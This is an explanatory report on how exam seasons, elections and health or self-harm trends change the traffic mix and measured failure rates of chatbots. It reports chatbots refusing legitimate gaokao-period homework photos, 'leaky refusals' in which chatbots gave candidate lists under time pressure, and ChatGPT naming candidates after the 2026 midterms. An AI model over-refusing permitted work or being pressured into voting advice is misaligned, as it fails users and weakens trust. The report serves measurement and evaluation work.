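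A course assistant only records what students ask that assistant. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied students' general use of ChatGPT in *How students (really) use ChatGPT*. They paid 36 undergraduates at a US public university $10 each to donate their full histories, so the students couldn't share only their more studious conversations. The 10,536 messages run from December 2022 to January 2024, and their number drops around spring break, over the summer and around the December holidays.

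The sample is small, however, and use was uneven. Students averaged 45 sessions with a standard deviation of 66, so a few heavy users may have shaped the curve. Twelve of the 36 students enrolled in October 2023. If they donated their histories then, at most 24 students could have contributed to the December 2023 count, and part of the second holiday dip is an effect of recruitment.

### How questions change near exams

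Reweighting can correct for a rise in student requests during exam weeks, but not for a change in the kinds of question students ask.

Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026), in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, looked for such a change in 100 conversations from each of five course datasets. Four of the datasets came from optional study tools in biochemistry, medical science and data science, where the busiest week accounted for 41.1% to 59.7% of the semester's use. When they compared each student's messages in ordinary and peak periods, they found that messages were 36% to 96% shorter in the peak periods and that signs of panic, such as "exam tomorrow", rose by 1% to 19%.

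A September sample of biochemistry questions would therefore poorly represent those asked in exam week. The shorter messages may leave out context that the model needs, which would raise the failure rate. They may also be simple requests for a definition, which the model is likely to get right. Kobler and colleagues did not check the accuracy of the replies, so it is unknown whether the failure rate within a topic rises or falls, if it changes at all.

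Their method also has weaknesses. They defined the peak as the week or weeks with the most use, without checking an exam timetable, so the comparison is strictly between busy and quiet weeks. They combined the signs of exam pressure into a score from 0 to 1, using weights based on their own teaching experience. The main text gives scores of 0.13 to 0.20 and the appendix gives 0.19 to 0.24, without explaining the difference. Both ranges are low, and the change in message length is easier to interpret than the score. They also excluded conversations with fewer than four messages, which probably removed many of the quickest exam-week questions.

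In the fifth dataset, use was steady through the semester, with no peaks. The data came from a computer science course that encouraged students to use an assistant for all their coursework. Whether exam weeks need separate test prompts therefore depends partly on how teachers have built the assistant into the course.

The study also gives a reason to be cautious about automated counts of schoolwork, including OpenAI's. In the medical science course, where students practised on past exam questions, a language model labelled 72% of conversations as related to an assignment, while human readers labelled only 7% that way. OpenAI uses a different labelling method and a broader category, so its error may be far smaller. But if its false-positive rate stayed high all summer, the seasonal fall would look smaller than it is.

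### Restrictions during exams

A provider can also change its own system for an exam. During the June 2025 gaokao, China's national university entrance exam, several Chinese chatbots, including Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao, declined to answer questions about photographs of exam papers, according to press reports at the time.

How such a restriction changes the failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. If a failure is a factual error, refusals lower the rate, because a chatbot that declines to answer makes no factual errors. If a failure is not helping with a legitimate request, the rate may rise, because the chatbot may also refuse a younger pupil who sends a photo of a homework problem. In either case, a bound calculated from ordinary weeks does not cover the restricted chatbot. The gaokao dates are public, so a provider can test the restricted version in advance and exclude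 those days from its estimates for the rest of the year.

### Failure rates and failure counts

When students leave for the summer, the number of failures and the failure rate can move in opposite directions. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a month in term time, 30 million of them from students. One in a million student requests fails, compared with 10 in a million of all other requests. These numbers and the changes in the table are invented.

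| Month | Student requests | Failures per million student requests | Other requests | Total failures | Failures per million requests overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary term | 30 million | 1 | 70 million | 730 | 7.3 |
| Holiday | 15 million | 1 | 70 million | 715 | 8.4 |
| Exams | 60 million | 3 | 70 million | 880 | 6.8 |

In the holiday month, the service has 15 fewer failures, but its failure rate rises by 15%. The rate rises because the service receives fewer of the requests that are least likely to fail, not because any user faces a higher risk than before.

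The size of the effect follows from the same arithmetic. If a service with *N* requests and an overall failure rate *F* loses *d* requests that fail at rate *f*, the overall rate changes by

*d* · (*F* − *f*) / (*N* − *d*)

Here that is 15 × (7.3 − 1) / 85, or about 1.1 per million. The rate rises if the lost requests fail less often than average and falls if they fail more often, but the number of failures can only fall or stay the same.

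The exam month is more worrying. Student traffic doubles and each student request is three times as likely to fail, so student failures rise sixfold, from 30 to 180. But the overall failure rate falls, because even at 3 per million, student requests fail less often than the others. A developer who watched only the overall rate would conclude that reliability had improved.

The holiday month could cause the opposite mistake. A developer with an alarm set at 8 failures per million would start looking in July for a fault that doesn't exist. If it released a new model in August, the return to 7.3 per million in September would look like an improvement. Failure counts can also mislead, because a service that doubles its traffic doubles its failures even if its replies haven't changed.

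Students probably have only a slight effect on ChatGPT's overall failure rate. At its term-time peak, US schoolwork would equal about 2.5% of worldwide traffic in June 2025. Assuming the failure rates from the ordinary term, the summer drop in schoolwork would raise the overall rate only from 9.8 to 9.9 per million. The failure rate of a homework app or a university's own assistant could change at least as much as the one in the table.

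Developers should therefore report both the failure rate and the number of failures for each period, along with the number of requests on each topic. They should report upper bounds the same way, because the number of failures a bound allows depends on traffic. A bound of 10 failures per million requests allows an average of up to 1,000 failures in a month with 100 million requests and 850 in a month with 85 million, if it holds for the traffic mix in both months.

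## Elections

Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reports that election questions made up less than 0.5% of all use of the company's products that year, rising to just over 1% shortly before the US presidential vote. In about two-thirds of these conversations, people asked Claude to explain political systems, policies or current events, or to analyse data such as voting patterns.

OpenAI published counts of election queries, not their share of traffic. The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT election query redirects highlight concerns over AI's factual reliability* reports that ChatGPT received about two million queries about the results on election day and the day after, and about one million about the voting process in the month before. indy100's *Over 250,000 requests for US election deepfakes were rejected by ChatGPT* describes the same figures as replies that referred people to news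 agencies or to CanIVote.org, a nonpartisan voting site. If OpenAI counted only those replies, the totals leave out every election question that didn't trigger a referral. ChatGPT was already handling 451 million consumer messages a day in June 2024, so the counted queries about results made up about 0.2% of its traffic, or less, on those two days.

People asked about the results roughly a million times a day, compared with about 33,000 questions a day about the voting process in the preceding month. The main subject of election questions probably changed almost overnight, from how to vote to who had won. Replies on these two subjects go wrong in different ways. A reply about registration may give last year's deadline, while a reply about results may name a winner too early. A tester who tracked "elections" as a single topic would see its share rise but miss the change in its content.

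Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,273 US adults between 12 and 18 October, and 8% said they were using chatbots to find information about the 2026 elections. The figure was 11% among adults under 50 and 4% among those 50 and older. Of those who used chatbots this way, 76% looked up candidates' positions on the issues, 71% checked claims they had come across elsewhere, 40% wanted suggestions on how to vote, and 40% wanted practical information such as the location of their polling place.

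Failure rates depend on the number of requests, which surveys don't measure because they count people. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) follows a voter in West Virginia who spent hours going through every race on his ballot with ChatGPT. He would count once in Pew's survey and perhaps dozens of times in OpenAI's logs. Survey results also vary with the wording of the question. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that about one in eight voters used chatbots around the 2024 British general election. Prem and Kshirsagar (2026) cite a 2024 survey in which 27% of US voters said they asked AI tools about elections at least monthly. Chatbot use has grown since then, so the drop from 27% to Pew's 8% probably reflects different questions.

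Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published usage figures for the 2026 midterms. UA.NEWS's *2026 U.S. Elections* (2026), summarising the New York Times, reports that ChatGPT has one billion users, about five times as many as in 2024. If each user had asked about results as often as in 2024, ChatGPT would have received about ten million such queries in two days. This is a rough guess, because midterms attract less interest than presidential elections and the average user now sends more messages.

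### How much a small topic can move the overall rate

Suppose election requests make up a share *s* of traffic and fail *r* times as often as other requests, which fail at rate *f*. The overall failure rate is then

*F* = *s* · *r* · *f* + (1 − *s*) · *f* = *f* · (1 + (*r* − 1) · *s*)

If election requests fail 100 times as often as others, *F* is 1.495*f* when they make up 0.5% of traffic and 1.99*f* when they make up 1%. Raising their share by half a percentage point therefore raises the overall failure rate by a third. A developer with an upper bound of 10 failures per million on ordinary traffic would have to raise it to 13.3 for the weeks before the vote, even if the model's replies to any given question were no worse than before.

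The result depends heavily on *r*. If election requests fail only 10 times as often, the same doubling in their share raises the overall rate by 4%. If they fail 1,000 times as often, it rises by 83%. The increase cannot exceed 100%, because the number of election failures only doubles.

The size of *r* depends on what counts as a failure. In the October tests of seven chatbots for Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), 13.9% of answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. Liu and colleagues found errors in 2.17% of a course assistant's replies. If those two rates were comparable, *r* would be about 6, and the doubling in election traffic would raise the overall failure rate by less than 3%. But if only incorrect voting instructions count as failures, almost every failure comes from election requests, so *r* is very large and the overall rate nearly doubles with the traffic.

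### What changed when the result came in

This calculation assumes that election requests stay the same as their number grows. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, tested a similar assumption using WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Zu compared conversations from just before and just after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential race for Donald Trump on 6 November.

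The method, called regression discontinuity in time, fits one straight line to the conversations before the call and another to those after it. Conversations closer to the call get more weight. The quantity of interest is the gap between the two lines at the moment of the call:

*Y* = *α* + *τ* · *D* + *β*₁ · *x* + *β*₂ · *D* · *x* + noise

*Y* is 1 if a conversation has the feature under study, such as political content, and 0 otherwise. *x* is the time since the call, negative for earlier conversations, and *D* is 0 before the call and 1 after it. *α* is the level just before the call, *β*₁ is the trend before the call, *β*₂ is the change in trend after it, and *τ* is the jump at the call.

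Zu used the moment the race was called instead of election day because everyone knew the date in advance and interest had been building for months, but nobody knew the result. The method assumes that conversations would otherwise have changed smoothly through that night. Conversations from other countries provide a check, since the news and any technical fault in the data would have reached them too.

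Two language models labelled the users' messages. The main one agreed with human readers on whether a message was political in 85% of a test set. Zu counted a conversation as political if at least one message was, using a broad definition that includes help with government forms.

| Jump at the result call, in percentage points | United States | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Political share of all conversations | +3.9 | +1.0 |
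| Political conversations in which the user takes a stance | +8.5 | +1.6 |
| Political conversations with emotionally charged language | +6.4 | −0.4 |
| Election share of political conversations | +7.5 | +9.9 |
| Stance-taking in political conversations on other subjects | +8.5 | +2.8 |

The changes in stance-taking and emotional language outside the United States are statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the United States, the 8.5-point jump in stance-taking is large, because only 8.2% of political conversations in WildChat as a whole contain a stance. Users' language also became more hostile in US conversations with a stance, where emotional intensity rose by 0.55 on a scale from 0 (calm) to 3 (hostile).

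Stance-taking rose by just as much in political conversations about subjects other than the election, such as immigration, welfare and the courts. The content of those topics had changed, so a tester who tracked only their shares would have missed the change. Updating the topic shares would have been enough if the rise had been a mix shift, with people asking more about the election and election conversations being more opinionated than other political ones.

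Suppose a chatbot wrongly takes sides in 1,000 of every 100,000 political conversations where the user has expressed an opinion, and in 100 of every 100,000 where the user hasn't. If users express opinions in 8.2% of political conversations, the overall failure rate is 174 per 100,000. If that share rises to 16.7%, the failure rate becomes 250 per 100,000, which is 44% higher, even though the topic's share of traffic hasn't changed. The two failure rates in this example are invented. Zu did not examine the chatbot's replies, so whether failures rose that night is unknown. Reweighting by topic can't correct for this kind of change, but a tester who also separated conversations by whether the user had expressed an opinion could account for part of it.

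The evidence for a jump in stance-taking is stronger than the evidence for a jump in the volume of political talk. When Zu used the second labelling model's labels instead of the main model's, the jump in the political share shrank from 3.7 points to 0.24 over a 28-day window, but stance-taking still jumped by 9.2 points. The jump in stance-taking also stayed between 7.7 and 8.2 points when Zu varied the window from 7 to 42 days, and fake call dates earlier in the autumn produced almost no effect. Moving the cutoff six hours earlier still gave a jump of 7.7 points, but moving it six hours later gave only 2.0, evidently because users had begun to react as the returns came in overnight.

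The automated scripts that Hicke and Tomlinson found in WildChat after September 2024 are a more serious worry, because the election was called during that period. Zu's main estimate of the political share uses about 112,000 US conversations from the twelve days around the call, or 9,400 a day. That is more than twice the dataset's worldwide daily average, which suggests that scripts were still in the sample.

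Zu found no sudden change in total traffic at the call, but the 95% interval for US traffic runs from a 95% fall to a roughly fourteenfold rise. A script that began sending opinionated political messages that night could therefore have produced some of the jump. However, a single script would probably have stuck to one subject, and the opinionated conversations covered many. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

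### How often chatbots get election questions wrong

Several groups have tested chatbots on US election questions since autumn 2025. The largest test, by IFPG, covered 151,872 answers about 63 House, Senate and governor's races, according to Gardner's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026). States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) describes two smaller rounds of tests on ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries. The other tests in the table come from ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) and from the start-up Forum AI, whose results appear in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

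| Test | Date | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United, ChatGPT | September–October 2025 | A verifiable factual error | 8.2% |
| States United, Google | September–October 2025 | A verifiable factual error | 6.9% |
| States United, both | January–February 2026 | A verifiable factual error | 0% |
| Forum AI, four chatbots | Published May 2026 | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
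| ISD, general questions in English | Published September 2026 | Incomplete, inaccurate or outdated | 29% |
| IFPG, voting logistics | October 2026 | Inaccurate or outdated | 13.9% |
| IFPG, voting logistics | October 2026 | An error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |

These figures can't be read as a trend, because the groups asked different questions and counted different things. ISD's 29% includes the 16% of answers that were only incomplete or unclear. Only 12% of answers could have seriously misled a voter, including two from Meta's Muse Spark that gave the election date as 4 November instead of 3 November. Forum AI's results depend even more on what counts as a failure. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, but 90% failed once the testers also counted bias and poor choice of sources.

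The 13.9% average also combines very different error rates. On IFPG's voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten, according to NPR. If all seven chatbots answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%. The overall average would reflect voters' experience only if people used all seven equally, but ChatGPT is by far the most widely used chatbot in the United States.

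Some of the errors were serious. When asked about voting in Michigan's 4th congressional district, Claude gave deadlines for registering online and by mail that were later than the real ones, so a voter who relied on them could have missed the chance to register.

Anthropic's objection that IFPG tested Claude partly through a programming interface is similar to one Google and Meta made about an earlier test. They said that test had not used their consumer products, as Inc.'s *AI Chatbots Like GPT-4 Share Harmful Misinformation, Study Says* reports. In early 2024, election officials and researchers had questioned five models through programming interfaces and rated more than half of the answers inaccurate, according to AP's *Chatbots' inaccurate, misleading responses about U.S. elections* (2024).

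The objection is fair, because a bound applies only to the tested system. On Claude's website, for example, a banner directs people with voting questions to TurboVote, a nonpartisan service. The banner could help a voter notice a wrong deadline, though the reply would still be wrong. IFPG compared the website with the interface only in an internal study, and publishing that study would help settle the matter.

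### Clean results and what they leave out

States United's second round is the only test in the table without a failure. It collected 402 responses about elections in Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania. If these were independent draws from voters' questions, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.7%.

But many of the 402 responses contained nothing that could be wrong. Around 2 February, Google began replacing its written summaries of election queries with a list of links and nine words of text. All 79 responses that States United collected through one of its Google accounts were like this, as were many from its other Google sessions. At most 323 responses were written answers, so the bound on their failure rate is at least 0.9%. The improvement since the autumn is still too large to be chance, although the first round covered six states and the second only three.

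The definition of an error also affected the results. ChatGPT left at least one declared candidate out of 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. States United coded these answers as incomplete, not inaccurate. Arizona accounted for much of the problem because it had at least nine declared candidates and new ones were still filing during the test. A complete list could become incomplete within days, even if the question and the model stayed the same.

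Eight months later, IFPG found that ChatGPT gave wrong or outdated answers to one in ten voting questions. The difference could come from more specific questions, stricter marking, changes to the model, or election rules and deadlines that had changed since the winter. The published results don't separate these explanations, and a tester who wanted to apply the winter bound in October would have to rule out all of them.

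A test of single messages can also miss failures that take several turns to appear. NPR asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI which candidates to vote for in New York, posing as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter. All five declined at first. When NPR's reporters said they were in a hurry and asked for a quick list, every chatbot except Gemini provided one. IFPG's researchers call these replies "leaky refusals". If recommending candidates counts as a failure, a test of only the opening questions would have found no failures.

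Anthropic's own results are similar. Its models responded appropriately to at least 99.8% of the 600 single prompts in its April test, but only 90% and 94% of the time in simulated conversations where someone tried to use Claude for an influence operation over several messages. These conversations were a different and probably harder task, so the number of messages may explain only part of the gap.

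### Changing answers to fixed questions

Zu measured changes in what people asked but did not study the answers. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions almost every day from July to November 2024 and recorded how the answers changed. They wrote 573 questions and asked each in 22 variations, such as adding "I am a Democrat", for a total of 12,606 prompts. Twelve models gave more than 16 million responses, according to Fortune (2025).

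Cen and colleagues asked some questions whose answers should depend on the state of the campaign and others whose answers should not. If a model's answers to the second kind change, the cause is probably a change the developer made to the model or the software around it, rather than the news. Changes in answers to the first kind could come from the campaign, the developer's changes or both.

Cen and colleagues found both gradual drifts and abrupt shifts. Some shifts coincided with announced updates, while others had no known explanation. The changes were often mild but persisted across questions. They suggest that developers may have adjusted their safeguards in response to debates or scandals, but did not trace any shift to a specific event.

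This means a failure rate can change while the requests stay the same. Repeating a fixed set of prompts is the most direct way to detect this. But Cen and colleagues mostly compared the wording and content of answers, so their results don't show how much the failure rate changed. A fixed set also becomes less representative as a campaign goes on, because testers can't add questions about later events without losing part of the comparison.

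A smaller audit of ChatGPT measured a rate before and after an election. Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) recruited ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races and had them install a browser extension that sent questions through their accounts. This avoids the objection about programming interfaces, because ChatGPT answered as it would for any user. CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you* (2026) compares answers from 160 users before the midterms with those from 167 users between 11 and 14 November. The results are preliminary.

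Some questions named a priority, such as the cost of living, and asked whom to vote for. Before the election, ChatGPT explicitly recommended a candidate in 2 of 576 answers. If a recommendation counts as a failure, the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.1%. The true bound is somewhat higher because each user sent every question four times, so the answers aren't fully independent. A week after the election, ChatGPT named a candidate in 34 of 616 answers, or 5.5%, about five times the earlier upper bound.

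CITP also changed its questions slightly after the election, asking "Who should I have voted for?" instead of "Who should I vote for?". It can't tell whether ChatGPT was reacting to the past tense or whether its behaviour had changed because the election was over. The distinction matters little for a failure rate over real traffic, because real users would also switch to the past tense. It does matter for the fix, because a developer could have found a problem with the past tense in September by including such questions in its tests. A recommendation made after the polls have closed also does less harm, because it can no longer influence that vote.

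ChatGPT's sources changed over the same period. Before the election, 78% of its answers to these voting-advice questions cited Democracy Works, the organisation whose voting information OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, but a week afterwards none did. The average answer also shrank from 506 words to 377. CITP could not establish whether the loss of this source led to the recommendations, but results from an October test clearly do not apply to the system people were using in mid-November.

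At the end of each session, participants also asked ChatGPT what it could tell about them from their past conversations. According to its answers, 41% of first-round participants and 50% of second-round participants had discussed political subjects with it. Both figures may be inflated because the audit had just sent political questions through the same accounts, though the increase could reflect a rise in political use.

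Companies also change their rules from one election to the next, so old results are less useful. In 2024, Google generally restricted Gemini's answers about elections, and OpenAI sent voters with procedural questions to CanIVote.org. Two years later, both companies let their chatbots answer such questions, as Prem and Kshirsagar describe. The change probably made answers more useful but also created more opportunities for factual errors, because a chatbot that refuses or redirects can't give a wrong deadline. The net effect on voters is unclear, since some voters turned away by chatbots in 2024 may have found worse information elsewhere.

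### The French snap election of 2024

A developer knows the date of a US midterm election years in advance, but a snap election may leave only a few weeks to prepare. On 9 June 2024, President Emmanuel Macron dissolved France's National Assembly and called elections for 30 June and 7 July. The next legislative elections had been due in 2027.

Anthropic had trained Claude on data that ended in April 2024, so Claude could not give the new dates and had no information that an election was coming. A tester who asked in May when France would next elect its parliament would have marked 2027 as correct. By the evening of 9 June, that answer was wrong. The failure rate could have gone from almost zero to almost 100% in a day, with no change in the wording, the users or the model. No number of prompts in May would have revealed this, because the correct answer did not yet exist. The same problem arises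 with other sudden news.

Anthropic added Claude's knowledge cutoff date to the system prompt and told users about the cutoff in an election banner, without retraining the model. Anthropic says this helped users understand the model's limitations and encouraged them to consult official sources. Whether it lowered the failure rate depends on the definition of failure, because a reply that explains that Claude's information stops in April and refers the user to the French authorities contains no factual error but doesn't answer the question.

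Chatbots can now search the web, which addresses the problem more directly. In April 2026, Anthropic tested whether Claude would run a search when people asked about the US midterms, using more than 600 prompts (just over 200 questions, each phrased three ways). Claude Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95%. If the 600 prompts were independent, the 95% upper bound on Opus 4.7's rate of not searching would be about 10%. If all three phrasings of a question always gave the same result, the test would have only about 200 independent prompts, and the bound would be about 12%.

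A model can search and still give a wrong answer. States United found that Wikipedia was the most used source for questions about candidates, and its volunteer-maintained pages can lag behind official filings. Answering without a search is sometimes fine, since some facts about an election stay the same for years.

For a newly called election, an answer from training data would almost certainly give the wrong date. Even if every search led to the right answer, Opus 4.7 would be wrong about 8% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 about 5%, assuming they searched as often as they did in the midterm test. The real rates could well be higher, because Claude has reason to expect the 2026 midterms, which makes searching an obvious step. In June 2024, a question about France's next parliamentary election would have seemed to have a settled answer, with the vote three years away.

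## Health and self-harm conversations

More than 5% of ChatGPT messages concern healthcare, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), and one in four regular users asks about it in a given week. An estimated 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thinking, about a hundredth of the healthcare share. A seasonal rise in health questions can therefore noticeably change the overall failure rate. The same proportional rise in self-harm messages hardly changes it, although a bad reply to one of them can do far more damage.

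Traffic about health and self-harm can vary with the hour and the season, and it can jump after an outbreak, an official health warning or a publicised suicide. Chatbot records show the daily pattern fairly well, but most of the evidence on seasons and surges comes from search engines.

### Health questions by day and by night

*How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 health conversations from January 2026, again excluding business and educational accounts. About 22% came from the United States. A language model assigned each conversation one of 12 intents. More than 40% sought general information, such as how a medicine works, and nearly one in five dealt with particular symptoms, test results or conditions. In one in seven of these more personal conversations, the user was asking on behalf of someone else, often a child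 or an ageing parent. This matters for counting failures because a dose that is right for the user may be wrong for a baby.

*Health Check* (Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah, 2026) reports that emotional wellbeing accounted for 3.4% of health conversations with Copilot in the morning and daytime, 4.3% in the evening and 5.2% at night. Questions about symptoms also rose at night. *Health Check* suggests that people turn to Copilot when they can't easily reach a clinician, a pharmacist or their family. The full study adds that people may have more time to reflect in the evening.

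Part of the night-time rise may come from people switching to phones. Conversations about emotional wellbeing are 75% more common on phones than on desktop computers, and a larger share of health conversations happens on phones at night. But if the 75% gap is the same at all hours, switching devices could explain the whole rise only if the phone share of health conversations went from 19% by day to 100% at night. So people probably do ask more about their emotions at night, whichever device they use.

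These percentages are shares of health conversations, not of all Copilot traffic. They also leave out many conversations about mental health, because the researchers sampled from the topic "Health and Fitness". Microsoft has a separate topic, "Personal Growth and Wellness", whose definition in the 2025 report by Costa-Gomes and colleagues begins with mental health. The 5.2% is therefore a poor guide to how much of Copilot's night traffic comes from people in distress.

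OpenAI's best-known figure on timing doesn't show whether health questions are unusually common at night. OpenAI reports that seven in ten US health conversations on ChatGPT happen outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. If conversations were spread evenly around the clock, 62.5% would fall outside those hours, or 73% if OpenAI also counted weekends as outside clinic hours. But people sleep for part of that time, so an even spread isn't the right comparison. OpenAI would have to compare health conversations with its other traffic hour by hour.

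### Winter illness and insurance enrolment

One month of records covers 31 daily cycles but only a small part of one yearly cycle, and January is an unusual month for health. Costa-Gomes and colleagues warn that New Year's resolutions may have raised the share of fitness and lifestyle questions, which made up 9% of the total. January also falls in the northern winter, when colds and flu are common. A developer who used these shares to reweight test results for July could give too much weight to questions about diet plans and coughs, and couldn't tell from the study how large the error was.

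Health insurance enrollment is seasonal. In most states, people buying their own insurance had from 1 November to mid-January to choose a plan for 2026. OpenAI counts 1.6 to 1.9 million messages a week about health insurance, including questions about comparing plans, enrolling and disputing bills. It published that figure in early January, when millions of Americans faced sharply higher insurance costs (Bove, 2026, *OpenAI suggests ChatGPT play doctor as millions of Americans face spiking insurance*). OpenAI doesn't date the insurance count, but its figures for areas far from a hospital come from four weeks in late 2025. If the insurance count comes from the same weeks, it covers the busiest part of the year.

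Even at 1.9 million a week, insurance questions would be only about 0.01% of ChatGPT's traffic in June 2025, so a seasonal doubling would barely affect the overall failure rate. Changes in the correct answers are a bigger problem. Enhanced federal subsidies for these plans expired at the end of 2025, so an estimate of someone's monthly premium could be right for December and far too low for January. Reweighting by topic can't correct for this because the change happens within a topic.

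OpenAI's monthly topic shares combine health with tutoring and how-to advice, so they can't show how health questions alone vary over the year. In its update for the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI lists health-related documentation among the fastest-growing workplace tasks, but one first quarter isn't enough to distinguish growth from a winter peak in paperwork. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) applies an adapted version of Microsoft's intents to conversations from four countries in the Global South, dated December 2022 to February 2026. That period includes three full calendar years, so the data could reveal a yearly cycle if each month contains enough conversations.

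Google searches about health follow a yearly cycle. Soreni, Cameron and colleagues (2019), in *Seasonality Patterns of Internet Searches on Mental Health*, studied five years of weekly data from Ontario, Canada. Searches related to the word "health" were on average 31.6% higher at their winter peak than at their summer low, while searches for the neutral word "how" had no yearly cycle. *Winter peaks in web-based public inquiry into epistaxis* found that searches about nosebleeds also peaked in winter in seven of eight countries.

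Suppose health requests on a chatbot varied as much as they did on Google in Ontario, from 5% of traffic in summer to 6.6% in winter. If health requests failed ten times as often as other requests, the overall failure rate would be about 10% higher in winter. A developer could cover that with a modest safety margin, as long as the failure rate for health requests stayed the same.

### OpenAI's estimates for self-harm

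The main public figures on self-harm come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025). OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Because only the second estimate includes implicit signs, dividing one by the other wouldn't give the number of messages each person sent.

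OpenAI warns that both estimates may shift materially as its methods and users' behaviour change. Labelling errors matter even more for a topic this rare. Suppose the true share is 0.05%, and the system catches 80% of these messages and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of all others. It would then flag 0.05% of messages, the same as the true share, but a fifth of the flagged messages would be false alarms.

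The flagged share would rise to 0.06% if the true share rose by a quarter, or if the true share stayed the same and false alarms doubled, perhaps because schools were teaching *Romeo and Juliet*. Unless someone checked the labels by hand each season, a monthly series of flagged messages could therefore show a convincing seasonal pattern caused entirely by homework.

OpenAI also compared ChatGPT's responses under the August 2025 version of GPT-5 with those under an update from 3 October. The two narrower results come from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

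| Test of difficult self-harm conversations | Failures in August | Failures in October |
|---|---|---|
| Reply does not fully meet OpenAI's standards | 23% | 9% |
| Disallowed content when the user expresses intent | 12.6% | 6.7% |
| Disallowed content when the user seeks instructions | 19.5% | 11.0% |

The first test used more than 1,000 conversations. With 90 failures in 1,000, the exact 95% upper bound would be about 10.6%, but it would apply only to conversations like those in the test. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to draw out bad replies, and it cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The failure rate in real self-harm conversations is probably lower, but this test can't show how much lower.

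OpenAI published only a relative change for real traffic, an estimated 65% fall in the rate of replies that didn't fully meet its standards. That could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. Without the rate before or after the change, outsiders can't calculate the expected number of failures.

Clinicians also disagree about what counts as a failure. When they rated replies about mental health, emotional reliance and suicide, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. A developer that reports a test with no failures should therefore say who judged the replies and how it resolved disagreements, because a second clinician might well have found some.

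OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), an update published on 14 May, reported that safe-response performance improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. It gave no new figures for shares of users or messages. If the 50% means that the share of safe replies grew by half, that share was at most two-thirds beforehand, because it can't exceed 100% now. At least a third of the replies in this deliberately hard test would then have failed before the improvement.

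The update lets ChatGPT carry short notes about serious warning signs from one conversation into a later one. A harmless-looking question may call for a different reply if the same person expressed suicidal thoughts the day before. A tester who replays only the second conversation leaves out the information that should change the reply.

No provider appears to have published monthly figures for the share of conversations that involve self-harm. OpenAI's October figures are a single estimate, so they can't show whether these conversations become more common in winter, at exam time or after a celebrity's death.

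### Winter peaks in mental-health searches

The nearest substitute is research on search engines. *Seasonality in seeking mental health information on Google* (Ayers et al., 2013) tracked mental-health searches in the United States and Australia from 2006 to 2010. It used wavelet analysis, which separates a series into cycles of different lengths, and then compared average winter and summer volumes. The difference was 14% in the United States (95% interval 11% to 16%) and 11% in Australia (7% to 15%). Among US searches on particular conditions, the difference ranged from 7% for anxiety to 37% for eating disorders.

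The seasonal swing in searches about suicide was towards the upper end of the range. Scientific American's *Mental Health-Related Google Searches Decline in Summer* reports that they fell by more than 24% from winter to summer, which corresponds to a rise of almost a third from summer to winter.

As with school calendars, comparing the two hemispheres helps rule out worldwide causes, such as a news story or a change to Google's software. *Do Seasons Have an Influence on the Incidence of Depression?* found the same pattern in searches for depression, which rose in each country as temperatures fell.

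However, both countries have their long school holidays in summer, so students looking up depression for a psychology course would produce a winter peak in both hemispheres even if nobody's mood changed. Ayers and colleagues examined academic interest and media coverage as explanations and rejected both. These explanations would need to be tested again for chatbots, since schoolwork is a much larger part of their use.

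The evidence for a seasonal cycle in suicide searches is mixed. Soreni and colleagues found winter peaks in Ontario for searches about depression, anxiety and four other conditions, but no significant yearly cycle for suicide. A cycle may still exist there, because a single province provides fewer searches and a few heavily reported deaths could hide a modest seasonal change. Still, the American result isn't enough for a developer to assume that self-harm conversations rise by a third every winter.

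Soreni and colleagues found mostly larger seasonal differences for the other conditions than Ayers and colleagues did. Searches for depression were 28.7% higher at the winter peak, and searches for anxiety were 21.2% higher. Soreni and colleagues suggest that Ontario's more uniform geography may partly explain the gap. The measures could also explain some of it, because Soreni and colleagues compared the winter peak with the summer low, while Ayers and colleagues compared averages over whole seasons.

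The peak in Ontario's depression searches also moved, from the second week of February in the first winter to about seven weeks earlier in the fifth. A developer that prepared a special test for February based on one year's records could have missed the peak four years later.

### Surges after publicity

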